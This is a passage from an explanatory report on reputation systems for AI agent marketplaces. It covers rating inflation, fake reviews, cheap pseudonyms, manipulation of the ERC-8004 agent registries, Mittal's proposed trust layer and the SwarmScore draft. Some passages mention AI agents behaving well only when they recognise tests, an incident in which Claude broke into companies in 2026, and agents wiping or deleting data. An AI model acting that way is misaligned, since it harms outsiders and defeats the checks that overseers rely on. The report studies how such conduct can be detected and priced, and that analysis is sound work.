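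A government guarantee would help pay victims, but it would also let developers ignore the part of the damage that taxpayers cover. The government could charge each developer for the guarantee according to its risk, but it would then face the same measurement problem as private insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also proposes a mutual, an insurer that the developers of the leading models would own together. Members would have reason to inspect one another because each would help pay for the others' accidents, and they know better than most insurers what to look for.

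## Reputation systems for AI agents

A reputation system needs only a public record of past dealings, usually ratings, and no certifier or insurer. The record is based on an agent's real work, so an agent can't earn a good one just by recognising tests and behaving well during them. But the record depends on what people notice and choose to report, and sellers have many ways to distort it.

### How a record keeps a seller honest

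In the earlier example, a seller with a good record could save $15 per contract by secretly cutting safety, which would raise the chance of an incident from 1% to 4%. If every incident appears on the record, cheating loses money if a bad record costs the seller more than $500 in future profit. A trusted seller earns $15 per contract after paying for safety, so $500 is the profit on about 34 contracts. If buyers report only one incident in five, the threshold rises to $2,500, the profit on 167 contracts.

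Reputation therefore works best on sellers that expect plenty of future business. A start-up about to run out of money has little to lose from a bad reputation.

Ratings can reveal ordinary quality quickly. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) fits a model of rating behaviour to eBay data. After 25 transactions, the model identifies a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time.

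### Why ratings miss rare harm

Serious accidents are much rarer than late parcels. Suppose a risky agent causes serious harm once in 1,000 jobs and a safer one once in 10,000. Suppose also that a buyer initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be either.

| Jobs completed | Chance the risky agent has a clean record | Chance the safer agent has a clean record | Chance that an agent with a clean record is the safer kind |
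|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 98% | Almost 100% | 51% |
| 300 | 74% | 97% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% | 94% |

A buyer can learn almost nothing here from 25 transactions, the number that was enough on eBay. A seller needs about 30,000 clean jobs to show with 95% confidence that its agent does serious harm less than once in 10,000 jobs. These figures assume that somebody reports every accident. If people notice and report only one in ten, the risky agent has a 97% chance of an apparently clean record after 300 jobs, and the seller needs about 300,000 jobs with no reported accidents to show the same thing.

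Popular agents can build a long record quickly. With 1,000 customers who each assign 30 jobs a month, an agent completes 30,000 jobs in a month. A new seller with ten such customers would need more than eight years to complete as many.

A rare disaster also barely changes an agent's average rating. If an agent earns five stars on 9,999 jobs and one star on a job where it wiped a company's records, its average is 4.9996. A reputation system should therefore list serious incidents separately. It also needs to accept reports from outsiders, because the companies that Claude broke into in 2026 weren't customers and would never have rated it.

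### Ratings that only go up

On a large online marketplace for freelance work, employers' average rating of workers rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect five stars grew from 33% to 85% in six years, so five stars no longer showed that a job was in the best third, only that it wasn't in the worst 15%.

Better work could explain part of the rise in ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) compared the ratings with two other measures of satisfaction. For ten months, the marketplace also asked employers for a private rating that neither workers nor future employers could see. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. The researchers also trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the text. The text became more positive over the years, but this accounted for less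 than half of the rise in ratings. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

Many employers seem to have inflated their public ratings to spare the workers. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars. As high ratings become normal, a mediocre one does more damage, so employers become even more reluctant to give it.

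The marketplace then began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches that generally hid who gave each rating. The private ratings immediately started to rise, although the written reviews changed little. Reluctance to harm a worker's prospects explains the rise better than fear of retaliation, because workers couldn't tell whom to blame.

Buyers may feel less sympathy for software than for a freelancer. Filippas and colleagues suggest that ratings are more spread out in impersonal settings, such as product reviews on Amazon, because raters feel less sympathy there. But a buyer may still rate an agent generously to protect the small company behind it. To counter this, a marketplace can ask buyers for facts instead of stars, such as whether the agent lost data or exceeded its permissions. It can also show how an agent ranks against its rivals, since agents can't all move up a ranking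 at once.

### Buyers who stay silent

The median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback, and even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%, according to figures from Nosko and Tadelis that Filippas and colleagues cite. Scores are this high partly because unhappy buyers often leave no rating. If, for example, 70% of satisfied buyers leave a positive rating but only 20% of dissatisfied buyers leave a negative one, the percentage of positive ratings will be higher than the percentage of satisfied buyers.

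| Sales that go badly | Positive share of ratings | Positive ratings as a share of all sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.4% | 68.6% |
| 10% | 96.9% | 63.0% |

The second seller disappoints five times as many buyers, but its usual score is only 2.5 points lower. Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing positive ratings by all sales, so that a sale with no rating lowers the seller's score. This widens the gap to 5.6 points. The marketplace must know how many sales each seller made. eBay has this information, but a public registry of agents may not.

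Some buyers stay silent because they fear retaliation. Saeedi found that the overall quality of eBay's marketplace improved after the company stopped sellers from retaliating against buyers who left negative feedback. A business may also want to hide that an agent leaked its data, so a reputation system for agents should probably accept some reports in confidence.

AI buyers could make missing feedback less common, because they can file a report after every job with almost no effort. But neither people nor agents can report harm they haven't noticed.

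### Reviews for sale

Some Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a full refund from the seller through PayPal. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers did this. It found about 23 such groups on a typical day in 2020, averaging 16,000 members each. Sellers of about 15% of the products also offered reviewers a commission, which averaged $6.24.

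Amazon marks these fake reviews as "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer does buy the product. The products' weekly reviews roughly doubled, and their average ratings rose for two to four weeks. Amazon deleted many reviews at once during the study, which let the researchers compare sellers who kept their fake reviews with sellers who quickly lost them. They concluded that fake reviews increased sales. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average to do so. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that the fake reviews had misled customers into buying poor products.

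Verified sales could be even cheaper to fake in a market for AI agents. A seller that hires its own agent through a second account pays itself and loses only the marketplace's commission. At a 5% commission, 300 fake jobs at $10 each cost the seller $150, compared with $3,000 for the 300 genuine test tasks in the earlier example.

A seller can also get misleading ratings from genuine customers. In the model in *Harvesting Ratings*, buyers rate value for money, so a low-quality newcomer can collect good ratings by charging low prices. Later buyers can't tell whether the ratings reflect quality or a discount. Showing the price paid next to each rating would help.

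### Starting again under a new name

A seller with a bad record can abandon it and register again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem with a game in which players get random partners each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2 points, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

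When names are permanent, players can punish a cheat in the next round, so everyone has reason to cooperate. When new names are free, a player can gain an extra point by cheating and come back as a newcomer. Established players can prevent this by treating every newcomer badly at first. A newcomer who cooperates while an established partner cheats loses 1 point instead of earning 1, so starting over leaves the cheat 2 points worse off, which is more than the cheat gained.

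Honest newcomers face the same penalty, however. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large group produces much more cooperation than one that penalizes all newcomers. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* similarly finds, using a different model, that players can defeat name-changing cheats only by rarely cooperating with strangers.

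Friedman and Resnick consider two ways around the problem. One is an entry fee, which lets established players trust newcomers but keeps out people who have little to gain from joining. The other is to give each person a single irreplaceable identity per marketplace. This identity doesn't have to reveal who they are. In a market for AI agents, it should belong to the person or company responsible for the agent, because anyone can make another copy of an agent. A company can close and start again, but this takes more effort than registering a new agent.

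### One seller posing as a crowd

The best evidence on how sellers manipulate ratings of AI agents comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains (public ledgers that no single company controls). Its Identity Registry gives each agent an identifier, its Reputation Registry stores feedback, and its Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work. The first two went live on Ethereum in January 2026.

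Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file listing at least one service. They found no Validation Registry in operation. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), which covers an earlier period, contains no case of a reviewer withdrawing feedback.

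To find reviewers who might be the same person, Xiong and colleagues traced which wallet first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. They flagged groups of reviewers whose money came from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
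| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The largest groups of reviewers with shared funding gave similar scores with the same tags to one agent after another, which looks automated. Shared funding alone doesn't prove that reviewers worked together, because one company could fund wallets for many genuine customers. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviews raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

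The registry doesn't allow owners to rate their own agents, but it checks only the wallet address, so an owner can use another wallet. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Even if ratings were limited to between 0 and 100, one extra perfect rating would have lifted the median agent's average above 90. The ratings also aren't comparable, because some reviewers enter a score out of 5 and others enter revenue in dollars.

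The ERC-8004 specification warns about unfiltered averages and leaves the filtering to other services, but Xiong and colleagues found no established system for judging the reviewers. They recommend medians, which an attacker needs about half of the ratings to fully control. They also recommend that the registry limit each reviewer's influence, treat wallets with the same funder as one reviewer, and tie feedback to a verifiable payment or task.

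Attackers don't yet have much money to gain by manipulating reputation scores. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, although that was still 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. A busier market would have more genuine reviews, but it would also give people more reason to post fake ones.

Buyers should also check whether an agent has changed owners. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a dishonest seller could buy one that already has a good record.

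### Limiting losses to fake sellers

By October 2026, blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 agent identities, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). The paper proposes limiting how much money fake identities can take, instead of trying to find them. Each agent sets a limit on how much money it trusts other agents with, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller.

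Suppose honest agents have extended a total of $20 in trust to a group of identities that one fraudster controls. They can never have more than $20 at risk in that group at one time, even if the fraudster adds thousands of identities that all praise one another. Each job uses part of this limit, which becomes available again only if the buyer is satisfied.

The limits held when the researchers tested a prototype on data from Ethereum and simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities. Approving a typical payment cost $0.04 to $0.21. But the system limits only how much buyers can lose in payments, so an agent hired for $5 can still delete a database worth $100,000. Honest new sellers start with no connections and must pay a fee to get their first one.

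### Mittal's trust layer

Agents increasingly hire other agents, and the formats they use to find each other list an agent's skills without showing how reliable it is. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes adding a "trust layer" with four main parts:

- An agent's claims come with evidence. For example, an agent might advertise that it summarises contract clauses correctly 91% of the time, and name the test, its date, the model version and an expiry date.
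- A buyer can first send a task to which it already knows the answer.
- Independent testers sign their results and publish them in a permanent log, with enough detail for others to repeat the test.
- Buyers record how jobs turned out. Sellers and testers can also post bonds, which they forfeit if their claims prove false.

Under Mittal's condition for honest advertising, pretending to be reliable must cost more than it earns. In the earlier worked example, buyers would pay a seller with 100 contracts $3,000 more if they believed its agent was safe, so passing off a risky agent as safe must cost more than $3,000. Proving that an agent is safe must also be affordable. Making the agent safe costs this seller $1,500, so if proving its safety costs more than another $1,500, the seller has no reason to make it safe.

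The risk of exposure adds to the cost of pretending. Mittal estimates this part of the cost as roughly:

cost of exposure = δ / (1 − δ) × p × g

Here g is the yearly gain from pretending to be safe, p is the yearly chance of exposure, and δ is what a dollar next year is worth today. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected cost of pretending is 10 × p × g, so reputation alone deters it only if the chance of exposure is above 10% a year. Suppose an agent completes 100 jobs a year and does serious harm once in 1,000 jobs, and buyers report one in five of these incidents. The chance of exposure is about 2% a year, so reputation provides only a fifth of the necessary penalty, and tests and bonds have to provide the rest.

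The trust layer is only a proposal. Mittal's simulation uses invented reliability figures, so it illustrates the theory without testing it. Mittal concedes that a seller and a tester could profit from colluding until buyers noticed, and that a public log exposes made-up results but not a biased choice of tests. Known-answer tasks are also better at revealing incompetence than rare harm, because an agent that does harm once in 1,000 jobs would pass almost all of them.

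### SwarmScore

*SwarmScore-Canary* (Stone, 2026) proposes a score out of 1,000 for agents that sell their services on a marketplace. It is an internet draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft isn't an approved standard and expires in March 2027.

An agent can earn 300 points for completing tasks, 300 for honouring payments, 150 for handling complex work, 150 for proving its identity and 100 for safety. The safety points come from hidden prompts that tempt the agent to do something harmful. The marketplace sends these prompts in separate test sessions, weights them by the seriousness of the danger and replaces some of them every month. The safety score covers the last 90 days and requires at least ten tests. The draft's worked example gives an agent 75 safety points, but the formula gives 89, and the error matters because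 the top tier requires 80.

An agent that failed every safety test could still score 900 overall. The draft keeps it out of the higher tiers, which helps only if buyers look at the tier as well as the total. A higher score also lowers an agent's escrow, the money a third party holds until the job is done. But for an otherwise perfect agent, raising the safety score from 0 to 100 points would lower the escrow only from 28% to 25% of the standard amount.

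SwarmScore handles multiple identities better than ERC-8004 because it counts activity per operator. Testing begins once an operator's agents together reach 25 transactions, 50 work sessions or a single job worth at least $5,000 within 90 days. If the marketplace knows which agents an operator runs, the operator can't avoid tests by spreading its work across many of them.

Stone lists several untested assumptions, including the crucial one that agents with higher safety scores cause fewer incidents. The draft calls for checking this assumption after 90 days, but there may be too few serious incidents by then to tell. The hidden prompts, like AIUC-1's adversarial prompts, may reveal little about accidents during ordinary jobs.

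### When the record belongs to an older model

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 jobs without an accident, and its seller then switches it to a cheaper model that causes an accident in one job out of 100. After 300 more jobs and three accidents, the agent's lifetime record is still 99.9% accident-free, but the new model's record is 99%. A score based on the last 90 days reflects the change only slowly. If the agent does the same number of jobs each day, 89% of the jobs counted in the score still come from the old model ten days after the switch.

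SwarmScore would mark a score as provisional for 30 days after a major model update, while Mittal would treat evidence about the old version as expired. Both approaches work only if the seller discloses the update or someone else detects it.

Resetting the whole record would also let a seller erase its accidents by releasing a slightly different version. Favourable evidence about one version should therefore not carry over to the next, but serious incidents should stay on the seller's record until tests show that the new version has fixed the cause.

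### Agents that fail together

Three highly rated agents provide less protection than they seem to if they all run on the same model. Suppose each is right 90% of the time and a buyer accepts the majority's answer. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if the agents' mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

Mittal considers such shared errors typical of networks of AI agents. An agent may give a fluent, plausible but wrong answer with no sign of doubt, and other agents with similar training may agree with it.

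Shared models also make safety records harder to interpret. If ten sellers each have 3,000 clean jobs with the same model, their 30,000 jobs are useful evidence about that model. But the model may have a flaw that only an unusual input triggers, and none of the ten may have received that input yet. Registries should therefore show which model and version each agent uses, so a company can choose a backup that runs on a different model.

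### What protection costs newcomers

The table compares four ways to run a marketplace. It assumes that a dishonest seller could make $2,000 before its record reveals the dishonesty, an honest newcomer earns $15 per contract, the marketplace charges a 5% commission, and tying up money costs a seller 10% a year.

| Rule | Cost to a dishonest seller | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can leave a rating | $0.81 for 300 fake ratings, at the price on Base | Nothing |
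| Only paying customers can leave a rating | About $150 for 300 fake $10 jobs | Nothing extra, but real customers are harder to find |
| Entry fee of $2,000 | $2,000 for each new identity | $2,000, the profit on 134 contracts |
| Refundable bond of $2,000 | $2,000 if somebody proves fault | About $200 a year, the profit on 14 contracts |

Requiring proof of payment is worthwhile because it makes fakes much more expensive at little cost to honest sellers, although $150 is still a small price for a good record. But outsiders harmed by an agent have no proof of payment, so a reputation system should let them report incidents separately and ask them for evidence of the harm instead.

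A bond costs honest newcomers less than an entry fee because they can get the bond back. But it deters dishonest sellers only if they expect to lose it. If victims can prove fault in only one case in five, the bond has to be $10,000, which costs an honest newcomer about $1,000 a year.

If a seller forfeited its $2,000 bond to the marketplace after every incident, even a safe agent would cost it an average of $20 per contract, more than the $15 the seller earns. A fairer rule is that the seller forfeits the full bond only for false claims and otherwise pays buyers their actual losses, as it would under a warranty.

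Scores that expire help newcomers because established sellers can't rely on old successes. But only large sellers can complete 30,000 clean jobs in 90 days, which takes about 333 a day. A small seller may have to rely on a certificate or an insured warranty to show that serious accidents are unlikely, and use its ratings to show that it does good work. It can also start with low-risk jobs, such as working on a copy of a customer's database before getting access to the original.
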